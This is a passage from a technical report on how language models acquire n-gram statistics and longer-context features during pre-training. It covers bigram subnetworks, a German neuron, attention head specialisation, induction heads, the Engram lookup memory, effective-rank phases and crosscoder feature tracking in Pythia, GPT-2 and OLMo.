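$P$ is the bigram prediction and $Q_{\text{mask}}$ is the masked model's prediction. The first term is their cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two are identical. $\bar m$ is the average of the mask's numbers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping weights. When $\lambda$ is 100, keeping half of the weights adds 50 to the total, while keeping 0.17% adds 0.17.

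The current token's embedding reaches the output even with most weights at zero, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives. The mask doesn't cover the embeddings, the normalisation parameters, or the output matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for each token.

The table shows the correlation with bigram predictions for four of the models. The small subnetworks are the sparsest ones whose correlation is within 0.04 of that reached by a search with no sparsity penalty.

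| Model | Whole model | Small subnetwork | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.953 | 7.2 million (8.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.959 | 1.4 million (0.17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.952 | 0.9 million (1.1%) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.7 million (0.10%) |

With more weights, the correlation rises to between 0.96 and 0.99, then stops improving at about 10 million weights in both small and large models. Bigram predictions therefore need a smaller share of the weights in a larger model.

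However, the search can also find bigram predictions that a model never learned. In an untrained Pythia 1B, with no penalty for keeping weights, it reaches a correlation of 0.896. If the untrained model receives the trained embeddings and output matrix, the correlation rises to 0.986, close to the fully trained model's 0.987. Apparently, much of the bigram information lies in the embeddings and output matrix, and the search can build the rest from random weights. These masks keep roughly half of the weights, which makes the task much easier than keeping only 0.17%, but the test shows that finding a subnetwork is weak evidence of what the model normally does.

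The location of the subnetwork is also weaker evidence than it seems. The first MLP contains more of the subnetwork than any other part does at every checkpoint tested, including the untrained model, so the location partly reflects the search itself. The paper suggests that earlier layers may receive larger gradients, the values that determine which way the search moves each number.

At the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82% of the subnetwork's weights are in MLPs and 18% are in attention. Most of the attention weights are in the matrices that determine what information a head passes on, rather than those that determine which tokens it attends to. This makes sense because a bigram prediction doesn't require attending to an earlier token.

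### Removing the subnetwork

Deleting the subnetwork and running what remains gives better evidence. On 1.2 million tokens of web text, deleting the subnetwork raises the loss about as much as deleting a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the whole model's predictions. Deleting a random set of weights, matched to the subnetwork's size in each part of the network, has almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, GPT-2 large produces only line breaks after "This is a sentence that". The subnetwork alone produces fluent pairs of words but no coherent sentence. Its output begins with "the best way to be the best to the same time".

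The weights that best preserve the whole model also overlap with the bigram weights. In Pythia 1B, they include 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15 times the share expected by chance.

So the model clearly needs these weights, though it may need them for more than bigrams. Every later layer receives the first layer's output, so deleting important weights there could disrupt many other computations. The random sets match the subnetwork in size and location, but their weights may differ in magnitude. Deleting random weights of similar magnitude would be a stricter comparison.

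*Bigram Subnetworks* also examines what the first layer does to hidden states. It fits a linear map from each layer's states back to the input embeddings and another to the final hidden states, then measures how far each map rotates a typical dimension. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the rotation back to the current token's embedding from 0 to 56 degrees and reduces the rotation to the final states from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks reproduce much of this change, far more than random subnetworks do.

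This fits the idea that the first layer makes a rough guess at the next token, but the paper does not claim this. Applying the output matrix directly to early hidden states is an unreliable way to read predictions from them. Training a linear map for each layer first is too permissive, because in Pythia 1B such a map recovers bigram predictions with a correlation of 0.936 from the input embeddings alone. Later layers may also contribute to these predictions. A 2024 study by Elena Voita, Javier Ferrando and Christoforos Nalmpantis, which the paper cites, found neurons throughout the network that respond to a particular token and promote likely next tokens.

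### The subnetwork peaks after the outputs

To follow the subnetwork over training, the researchers repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and at 21 checkpoints of a GPT-2-style model. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks match bigram predictions best around step 4,000 (about 8.4 billion tokens), more than 2,000 steps later than the whole model's outputs do. In the other two models the delay is over 1,000 steps. There are too few checkpoints to date the peaks exactly, but the subnetworks peak later than the outputs in all three models. The models thus keep improving their bigram predictions while their outputs move towards longer n-grams.

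After the peak, bigram predictions become harder to isolate. A subnetwork of an estimated 500,000 weights reaches a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. Over the same period, the subnetwork spreads into later layers and attention. The paper suggests that bigram predictions become harder to isolate because training reuses some of the weights for more precise predictions. The bigram information would then still be present, but mixed with other information.

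### German trigrams and a German neuron

A stored n-gram can also start to depend on longer context without a visible change in the prediction. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) found this in Pythia 70M, which has a neuron that responds strongly to German text.

They tested every neuron by checking how well a threshold on its activation separated German from English. To measure how much the neuron that best separated them matters, they replaced its activation on German text with its average on English text. This removes the information that the text is German without forcing the neuron to an unusual value. They then split the effect on the loss into a direct effect, which goes straight from the neuron to the output, and an indirect effect, which goes through later layers.

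The neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens, which is a unigram effect. It also acts indirectly, by enabling later neurons to recognise and continue particular German n-grams. Quirke and colleagues selected 189 trigrams with a large indirect effect and tested each after 20 random common German tokens, so that the model couldn't use the rest of a sentence to predict it.

The paper gives times as checkpoint numbers. The training steps below assume that it numbers all of Pythia's public checkpoints, starting with the untrained model as 0.

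| Checkpoint | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | 512 | The model learns almost all of the German trigrams |
| 13 | 3,000 | The neuron separates German from English with a score of 0.9 out of 1 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Disabling the neuron raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | The separation score reaches 0.97, and the trigrams begin to depend noticeably on the neuron |
| 100 | 90,000 | Disabling the neuron raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

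By late in training, disabling the neuron more than doubles the loss on the selected trigrams, even though the model's predictions of them hardly improve after the early jump. Comparing the model's outputs with n-gram predictions would therefore not reveal the change. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, because training gradually connects two parts that each formed earlier for another purpose.

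It is unclear why training connects them, since the connection doesn't lower the loss on these trigrams. The researchers suggest that it reduces interference. A small network has to represent more n-grams than it has neurons, so text can partly activate the representation of an unrelated n-gram. For example, the token "die" is an article in German and a verb in English, and a check for German could stop the German continuations from interfering with English text. If this is right, the benefit might appear on other text, which the trigram test doesn't measure.

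The early jump may partly reflect Pythia's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate increases. In an experiment by Belrose and colleagues, a slower warm-up barely changed when their small models went through the early n-gram phases, which makes this explanation less likely for n-grams in general. Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depend strongly on the neuron, so their results don't show how common such dependence is.

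At some point in training, 229 neurons separate German from English well. Most stop doing so soon after checkpoint 10, and disabling them hardly affects the loss. A neuron can therefore contain information about the wider context that the model barely uses.

### How attention heads divide up the work

A transformer layer usually has several attention heads, each of which selectively brings in information from earlier positions. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tracks all 16 heads of a small two-layer transformer over 50,000 training steps. The model has no MLPs, so its heads must store patterns that a normal transformer could store in its MLPs.

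Their measure indicates how precisely a head's weights have to be set. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ for the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss stays within it. The local learning coefficient measures how much this volume shrinks when the tolerance is halved:

$$\lambda = -\log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)} \quad \text{for very small } \epsilon$$

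Suppose moving one weight by a distance $w$ raises the loss by $w^2$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the weight can move up to 0.1 in either direction, and with a tolerance of 0.005, it can move up to 0.071. Halving the tolerance therefore shrinks the range by a factor of 1.41, or $2^{0.5}$, so the coefficient is 0.5. If a weight doesn't affect the loss, its range doesn't shrink and its coefficient is 0. Ten independent weights like the first give a coefficient of 5. A head that stores many separate patterns should therefore have a higher coefficient than a head that follows one simple rule.

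"Refined" means that the researchers can vary only one head's weights, or measure the loss on one kind of text. They estimate the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights and averaging the rise in loss. The method assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is rarely true partway through. Wang and colleagues therefore rely more on how the heads rank than on the exact coefficients.

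To identify what each head does, they replaced its output with its average and looked at the predictions that suffered most.

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | Stores fixed patterns of several tokens |
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | Attends to the token just before |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | Attends to the current token |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | Copies what followed an earlier occurrence |

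The tokens of a multigram don't have to be adjacent. One head helps with "prevent ... from" and "keep ... safe", while three specialise in pairs such as brackets, quotation marks or "neither ... nor". The gap between "prevent" and "from" can be any length, so even a stored pattern can extend beyond a window of four tokens.

When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed over training, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, the multigram heads have higher coefficients than the induction heads, and multigram heads that store more patterns tend to have higher coefficients. On computer code the order reverses, because the multigram heads' coefficients fall and the induction heads' rise, as one would expect if code contains fewer familiar phrases but more repeated names.

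A head's role can also change during training. At step 8,500, heads that later become previous-token or induction heads still help predict simple multigrams. Some of the first layer's multigram heads also stop storing certain simple patterns and start to support second-layer heads. Wang and colleagues tested this with a second-layer head that closes brackets. When they disrupted only the information it receives from the first layer's multigram heads, the loss on nested brackets rose. By the end of training, the same disruption had little effect on single brackets.

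### From stored patterns to copying

Induction heads can continue a pattern that the model has never seen in training, provided that it occurred earlier in the same text. They work together with previous-token heads. In "I want tea. You want tea. They want", the process has three steps:

1. At each "tea", a previous-token head adds the information that "want" came just before.
2. At the last "want", an induction head searches for positions where the preceding token was "want".
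3. It finds "tea" at those positions and raises the probability that "tea" comes next.

The model Wang and colleagues studied learned bigrams first, then multigrams, then formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads. The two kinds of head have to develop in roughly this order, because an induction head can't find a match until earlier positions record their preceding tokens. The two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart, and the later one became more specialised in punctuation and code.

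This makes the local share in hidden states harder to interpret. The record of "want" at "tea" is local information, and the chain-rule split would credit it to the previous token, but the model uses it to find the right word from much further away. A rise in the previous token's share could therefore be a sign that the model is learning to use longer context.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the arrival of induction heads as a sudden change in the model's behaviour. It doesn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay, and it also occurred when the researchers trained small models on another dataset. Once it has induction heads, the model is worse at predicting "coffee" as the continuation of the last sentence, because it now gives more probability to a repetition.

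### Storing n-grams outside the network

If a transformer spends part of its early layers recognising fixed local patterns, a separate memory for them should free those layers for other work. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this at DeepSeek and Peking University with a module called Engram. The module looks up the last two and last three tokens, including the current one:

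1. It treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token.
2. For each n-gram, eight hash functions calculate eight addresses in tables of learned vectors. The tables are far too small to give every n-gram its own row, but two different n-grams are unlikely to share all eight.
3. It joins the 16 resulting vectors into one.
4. It compares this vector with the current hidden state to calculate a gate between 0 and 1.
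5. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds it to the hidden state.

The gate is needed because the retrieved vector depends only on the last few tokens and may not fit the wider context. When it doesn't fit, a gate value near 0 suppresses it. In the published examples, the gates open at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

For the main test, Cheng and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models on the same 262 billion tokens. Such models have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Each model has 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active per token. In one model, the researchers removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts from each layer and in their place added a total of 5.7 billion parameters of Engram memory at layers 2 and 15.

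| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about named things (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

(The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores differ by 3.0.) All 27 benchmarks in the comparison improved, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, although single results such as PopQA's 0.2 points mean little. Reasoning often improved more than factual recall, which is surprising for a memory. Cheng and colleagues argue that the lookup does some of the early layers' work, leaving more of the network for reasoning.

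Cheng and colleagues support this with two comparisons of hidden states. When they apply the output matrix to each layer, the Engram model's early layers give predictions closer to its final ones. This method is unreliable in early layers, so the result isn't strong evidence by itself. The other comparison measures whether inputs with similar hidden states in one layer also have similar hidden states in another. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembles about layer 12 of the model without Engram, out of 30 layers. But they measured this at the last token of names, where an n-gram memory should help most, so the shift could be smaller on ordinary text.

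The best position for the memory also fits this account. In a smaller model with 12 layers, one Engram module reduced the loss most at layer 2 and helped less at deeper layers. Layer 1 was slightly worse than layer 2, probably because the gate needs some context from attention to filter out retrieved vectors that don't fit.

Engram also helped models use long texts. The comparison was between models that had reached the same loss in pre-training and were then trained further on inputs of 32,768 tokens. Engram raised the score for finding several facts planted in a long text from 84.2 to 97.0, and the score for tracking variables from 77.0 to 87.2. The score on the easiest retrieval test fell slightly, from 100 to 97.6. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to attention having to process less local context. The scores support this explanation only indirectly, and applying the chain-rule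 split to both models would test it more directly. If the explanation is right, the hidden states should become more local just after the lookup, and a larger share of the information in later layers should come from longer context.

The finished model relies on its Engram memory much more for facts than for reading comprehension. With the memory switched off, scores on factual tests drop to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while reading comprehension scores stay at 81% to 93%. The drop doesn't mean that a model trained without Engram would lack those facts, because this network trained with the memory present and would have gained little by storing them a second time.

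DeepSeek has since scaled up the design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters that looks up the last two, three and four tokens. In the earlier experiments, adding four-token lookups to a memory of 1.6 billion parameters slightly worsened the loss, probably because they took space from more frequent patterns. The new model also omits a small convolution that mixed retrieved information from nearby positions. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a Qwen model with Engram keeps this convolution.

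An n-gram memory doesn't always help. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained a model called Logos on about 805 billion tokens, with a similar memory of 1.77 billion parameters. The gates closed during training, and deleting the whole memory afterwards changed the loss on new text by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer released the model without it.

The architecture may explain the difference. In Logos, 17 of the 20 layers use Mamba-2, a recurrent design, and each of these layers includes a convolution over four neighbouring positions. The network therefore already had a way to combine nearby tokens with little computation. A programming error also caused the attention layers to train with a different optimiser from the one Vollmer intended, and he regards all his conclusions about the architecture as conditional on that. Training the same model without the convolutions would show whether they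 made the memory redundant.

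## How the geometry and features of hidden states change over pre-training

Researchers can also follow hidden states through training without n-gram labels. They can measure how many directions the states spread over, or track individual features, which are directions that represent something recognisable, such as "the previous token was a number". Neither method measures how local the information is, so linking either one to context requires separate evidence.

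### Effective rank

The spectral method describes the shape of the cloud that the hidden states form at one checkpoint.

1. Run the model on several thousand texts and save the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the average hidden state.
3. Find the principal axes. The first is the direction in which the states vary most, the second is the direction perpendicular to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along them, $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.
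4. Divide each variance by the total to get shares $p_i$.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares and raise $e$ to that power:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

This quantity, the effective rank, equals $k$ if the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions. A related measure, αReQ, is the exponent $\alpha$ in $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ and describes how quickly the variances fall from one axis to the next. The invented example below has three-dimensional hidden states at three checkpoints.

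| | Variances along the three axes | Shares | RankMe | αReQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a collapse | 216, 27, 8 | 86%, 11%, 3% | 1.6 | 3 |
| After an expansion | 6, 3, 2 | 55%, 27%, 18% | 2.7 | 1 |
| After a consolidation | 36, 9, 4 | 73%, 18%, 8% | 2.1 | 2 |

The effective rank cannot exceed the number of texts, so measuring it for a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states requires many thousands of texts. Unlike soft entropy, RankMe keeps the length of each hidden state and removes the average direction.

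### Three phases

In the NeurIPS paper *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to OLMo 2 1B and 7B and to Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens.

The effective rank collapses while the learning rate is still rising, then grows two- to threefold, and later falls again as variance concentrates along the leading axes. The paper calls these phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking"; this report calls them collapse, expansion and consolidation. The loss falls almost steadily throughout, so the phases don't show up in the loss curve. Intermediate layers go through the same sequence as the final one, and OLMo 2 7B may begin another round of expansion and consolidation late in training.

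Separate training runs in *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) support the last two phases. Effective rank also rose early and fell later in these models, which had 254 million parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens.

### How Li and colleagues measured memorisation

Li and colleagues connect the expansion to n-grams by comparing Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which predicts from counts but replaces the fixed n with the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data. For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they calculate the probability of the correct answer under both models by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The memorisation score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities.

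The ∞-gram model mostly uses short contexts. The matching run is at most four tokens long in 72% of cases and longer than eight in 1.3%. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the score rises during the expansion, peaks towards its end, and then levels off or falls slightly.

A high score means the two models rank the answers similarly, which doesn't require memorising any text. Both will usually give "Paris" a higher probability than "Ouagadougou", because "Paris" is more common. "Ouagadougou" also splits into more tokens, and each extra token lowers the product. A model could therefore get a positive score without using the question. Answer lengths are the same at every checkpoint, so they can't explain the peak. But the influence of word frequency on predictions changes during training, and a single score can't separate it from knowledge of longer n-grams. Separate scores for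 n from 1 to 5, as in the earlier studies of outputs, would be more informative.

The evidence about longer context is less direct. Scores on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improve during both expansion and consolidation. Accuracy on TriviaQA rises suddenly around the time the memorisation score levels off, so most of the gain comes during consolidation. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA, unlike SciQ, depends on long-range context.

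But a trivia question is usually only a sentence or two long, and answering it also requires factual knowledge. The scoring method may contribute to the difference too. A model gets no credit on an open question until it produces the right answer, so accuracy can jump even if the answer's probability has risen gradually. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer only has to score higher than the other options. A better test would measure how much each checkpoint's loss falls when the model is given more than the last four tokens.

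It is also unclear whether the leading axes, those with the most variance, contain the information that matters. Li and colleagues removed the top ten from the hidden states of fully trained models and retested the models on SciQ. Pythia 1B's accuracy barely changed, from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten axes, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about chance for four options. The ten leading axes are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task, even though consolidation is defined by the growing concentration of variance in the leading axes.

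Li and colleagues also produced all three phases in a small linear model that only sorts unrelated inputs into classes, with no context. The phases appeared when some classes were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Without either condition, the effective rank only grew and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, so they might go through the same phases even if they never moved from short contexts to long ones. The researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

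### Following features with a crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder can help show what individual directions in the hidden states mean, which effective rank doesn't. It learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Separate dictionaries for different checkpoints would be hard to match, because each would have its own numbering and might divide the same information differently.

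Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solve this with a crosscoder, which is one dictionary shared by all checkpoints. Let $h^{(t)}(x)$ be the hidden state of checkpoint $t$ at token position $x$. The crosscoder combines the states from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations, then reconstructs each checkpoint's state from that list:

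$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_t E^{(t)} h^{(t)}(x) + b\right), \qquad \hat h^{(t)}(x) = D^{(t)} f(x) + c^{(t)}$$

$E^{(t)}$ and $D^{(t)}$ are matrices learned for each checkpoint, $b$ and $c^{(t)}$ are constants, and $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Training makes the reconstructions accurate and penalises using many features.

Each column of $D^{(t)}$ gives one feature's direction at checkpoint $t$, and the column's length shows how strong the feature is at that checkpoint. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at some token, and its column has length 0 at step 256, 0.8 at step 2,000 and 1 at the end of pre-training. The feature then contributes vectors of length 0, 1.6 and 2 to the three hidden states. The penalty pushes the column's length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help.

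Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B, using 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The shared dictionary reconstructed hidden states about as well as separate dictionaries did.

Some features already exist in the untrained model. Their strength drops suddenly around step 128, recovers, and then gradually decays. Most others begin to form around step 1,000. In Pythia 160M, most features also turn nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions around then. Afterwards they rotate slowly.

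Ge and colleagues call the period before this turning point a statistical learning phase and the period after it a feature learning phase. The first name also fits other measurements of Pythia, whose loss on unigram and bigram text is lowest before most of the new features start to form. A model doesn't need features of the context to predict by token frequency, and the masking experiments on Pythia 1B suggested that much of the bigram information is in the embeddings and output matrix.

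Features for nearby tokens also form before features for longer context. In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appear mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to the wider context appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as do induction features, which help continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This is more direct evidence of a move towards longer context than the effective rank is, but it comes from one layer of one model, and only some features fit such simple rules.

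The trend was weaker in a broader test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, based on the text that activated them most. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

Features can also become more abstract without using more distant tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Features for particular tokens, such as the ending of "vans", gave way to features for whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy on the task had stopped improving. It is consistent with the probing result that a word's exact form becomes harder to read from hidden states than its base form.

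The design of a crosscoder may make such changes look more abrupt than they are. A crosscoder uses the same feature activations for every checkpoint, so a feature's strength and direction can change during training, but the tokens that activate it can't. If a detector for "refusal" slowly broadened to include "arrival" and "denial", the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading and another emerging.

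### The output matrix is learning too

The model's score for token $v$ is the dot product $h \cdot w_v$ of the final hidden state and that token's row in the output matrix. A prediction can therefore improve because the hidden state, the row, or both changed. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) studies the matrix separately by fitting a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints.

In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the matrix reorganises most between steps 512 and about 1,600. He et al. combined six measures of change, including how far features rotate and how much their strengths change, and looked for the period when all six were high. They decided beforehand that this period would end at about 3.2 times its starting step, so the result shows roughly when the reorganisation happens but not how long it lasts.

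The rows begin to group words by meaning at about the same time. In Pythia 160M, a probe could identify all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000. Before step 512, a probe that used only properties such as a token's frequency and length did about as well as the first probe, or better. This is consistent with the model learning how common tokens are before it learns what kinds of words they are.

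At first, the output matrix lags behind the hidden states. Combining Pythia 1B's hidden states from step 256 with the output matrix from step 1,000 reduced the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50 nats per token. With hidden states from step 512, the same matrix reduced the loss by only 0.15 nats.

After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. By step 512 in Pythia 6.9B's training, a probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance level. If each word is one token, "keys to the cabinet" is a quadgram, so the hidden state contained information from within the local window before the model could use it to choose the verb.

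The same delay affects token frequency. He and colleagues trained models of 31 million parameters and probed their hidden states for whether the next token would be common or rare. Early in training, the probe did better than the models' own predictions. Raising the learning rate of the output matrix alone closed this gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. It also changed the hidden states, because the whole network trained together.

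When the unigram and bigram phases appear in outputs may therefore partly depend on how quickly the output matrix learns. He and colleagues suggest that the early, short-lived features in the matrix may record the unigram phase, but they haven't tested this. Those features make up 24% of the dictionary for Pythia 1B. When they fitted a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%, so it depends heavily on the choice of checkpoints.

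### The turning points on one scale

All Pythia models process the same number of tokens per step, so results from different studies of Pythia can share one timeline.

| Tokens seen | Step | Models | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13–0.54 billion | 64–256 | 14M to 12B | Lowest loss on unigram and bigram text | Belrose and colleagues |
| 0.27 billion | 128 | 160M, 6.9B | Features from the untrained model weaken, then recover | Ge and colleagues |
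| 1.1–3.4 billion | 512–1,621 | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | Output matrix reorganises | He and colleagues |
| About 2.1 billion | About 1,000 | 160M, 6.9B | Most new features begin to form | Ge and colleagues |
| 2.1–10.5 billion | 1,000–5,000 | 6.9B | Previous-token features appear | Ge and colleagues |
| About 8.4 billion | 4,000 | 1B | Small subnetworks best match bigram predictions | *Bigram Subnetworks* |
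| More than 16.7 billion | After 8,000 | 12B | In-context learning visible on bigram text | Belrose and colleagues |
| 21–210 billion | 10,000–100,000 | 6.9B | Most induction and wider-context features appear | Ge and colleagues |

The table omits the spectral phases because Li and colleagues plot them without listing their dates. They report that the collapse coincides with the rise in the learning rate. In Pythia, that rise ends at step 1,430, or 3.0 billion tokens.

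Outputs, features and weights all change in an order that is consistent with a shift from short to longer context. Several changes also cluster between about 1 and 3.4 billion tokens, but the public checkpoints are too far apart to date them precisely. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so "around step 1,000" could be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

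The learning rate also reaches its maximum in this period, which could cause several of the changes at once. Experiments on small models give some evidence against this explanation. A slower warm-up barely changed the n-gram phases in outputs. When He and colleagues halved the warm-up, the output matrix's features still peaked at the same checkpoint. Nobody has run the same test for the collapse in effective rank.

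The output matrix of OLMo 2 7B seems to reorganise most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or roughly 38 to 117 billion tokens. That is over 30 times later than in Pythia by token count, but much closer as a share of the run (1–3% for OLMo and 0.4–1.1% for Pythia). The OLMo result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### Different meanings of compression

For OLMo 2 7B, the spectral study and the information plane both show expansion followed by compression. The early collapse also matches Conklin's finding that Pythia 410M's hidden states concentrate in fewer directions during the first thousand steps.

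Pythia 6.9B does not fit this pattern, because it is still expanding on the information plane late in training, when Li and colleagues find that its effective rank has begun to fall. Both findings can be right, since the information plane tracks how much information the hidden states carry about particular tokens, while effective rank tracks how evenly variance is spread.

In the earlier example, the expanded states have variances of 6, 3 and 2. If training doubles every state's coordinate along the first axis, the variance along that axis rises from 6 to 24 and the effective rank falls from 2.7 to 1.8. No two states have merged, so no information about the text is lost. The effective rank can also rise while a coarse measure of information about the current token falls, for example if the states for "bank" spread out in new directions according to topic.

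The evidence for OLMo 2 1B is less clear. Its path on the information plane moves back and forth and never settles into compression. Li and colleagues include it among the models with three phases, and its effective rank tends to be lower at checkpoints with higher SciQ scores. But in their fine-tuning experiment, checkpoints with more pre-training had a higher effective rank. The rank may fall for part of the run and then rise again, which would be consistent with the path on the information plane.

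Ge and colleagues, who use crosscoders, compare their two phases to fitting followed by compression. Their second phase starts around step 1,000, when new features begin to form. Li and colleagues' expansion begins at about the same point, at the end of the learning-rate warm-up. The same part of training can therefore count as compression in one paper and expansion in the other.

Feature directions can also change without affecting the effective rank. If all the hidden states rotated together by 90 degrees, every feature could end up perpendicular to its old direction, while the variances, and so the effective rank, stayed the same. The turning point in feature directions could partly be such a rotation.

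Measuring effective rank, total soft entropy and the n-gram shares on the same hidden states would show which of these changes happen together. For OLMo 2 7B, the covariance matrix needed for effective rank would add only about 17 million running totals per layer to the soft entropy measurement. The matrix should include every token position, because soft entropy does, while Li and colleagues used only the last token of each text.

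## Why training learns short contexts before long ones

Wherever researchers have compared a model's outputs with n-grams during training, the outputs matched token frequencies first, then neighbouring pairs, then longer contexts. The training loss averages the surprisal of the next token and has no term for how far back the useful context is, so the order has to come from the text, from gradient descent or from the architecture. As before, an n-gram includes the predicted token, so a bigram prediction uses one token of context.

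### The loss as a sum of gains

A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability has a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits. With $H_0$ for the unigram entropy, $H_N$ for the uncertainty that remains after $N$ tokens of context and $g_n$ for the drop that the n-th token back brings, the achievable fall in loss is

$$\log_2 V - H_N = (\log_2 V - H_0) + g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N$$

The term in brackets is the gain from knowing how common each token is. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, derive the same split for a single prediction:

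$$\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \log p(\text{next token}) + i_1 + i_2 + \dots + i_N$$

Here $i_k$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the k-th token back. It measures how much adding that token to the nearer ones raises or lowers the log-probability of the actual next token. In the earlier example, "account" follows "bank" 40% of the time overall, "savings bank" 70% and "river bank" 10%. When "account" comes next, "savings" therefore contributes 0.8 bits and "river" contributes −2 bits. The average of $i_k$ over all the text is $g_k$, which can't be negative.

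In real text, the nearest tokens usually improve a model's predictions the most. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a transformer learns short-range information first and longer-range correlations later. But a model that learns short contexts first may not learn them fully. In the same experiments, fairly small models trained with eight tokens of context could predict the first few tokens of a text better than the largest models trained with 1,024 tokens.

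The sum alone also doesn't explain why the model learns short contexts before long ones. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so the model could in principle make a small gain as early as a large one.

### A bigram seen 1,000 times

Suppose "cold tea" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, 20 times after each of 50 different words, as in "drank cold tea". The word "cold" occurs 10,000 times, and each of the 50 words comes before it 40 times. So "tea" follows "cold" 10% of the time, but it follows "drank cold" 50% of the time. In the other 8,000 cases, where "cold" comes after some other word, the next word is never "tea".

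A very simple model could have one weight for "tea" after "cold" and a separate weight for "tea" after each pair such as "drank cold". It adds the relevant weights to get its score for "tea". For either kind of weight, the total push from the gradient is the number of times "tea" followed that context minus the sum of the probabilities the model gave "tea" there. At the start of training, the model gives "tea" a probability of 1% in every context.

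| | Weight for "tea" after "cold" | Weight for "tea" after "drank cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that affect it | 10,000 | 40 |
| Push when the model predicts 1% | 900 | 19.6 |
| Push when the model predicts 10% | 0 | 16 |
| Fall in loss from learning it | 2,084 bits | 29 bits |

The bigram weight starts with a push 46 times as strong, because it pools the evidence from all 50 trigrams. Once it has raised the prediction to 10%, its push disappears, and what remains for the trigram weights is the part that the bigram couldn't explain. (The last row counts only whether the next word is "tea".)

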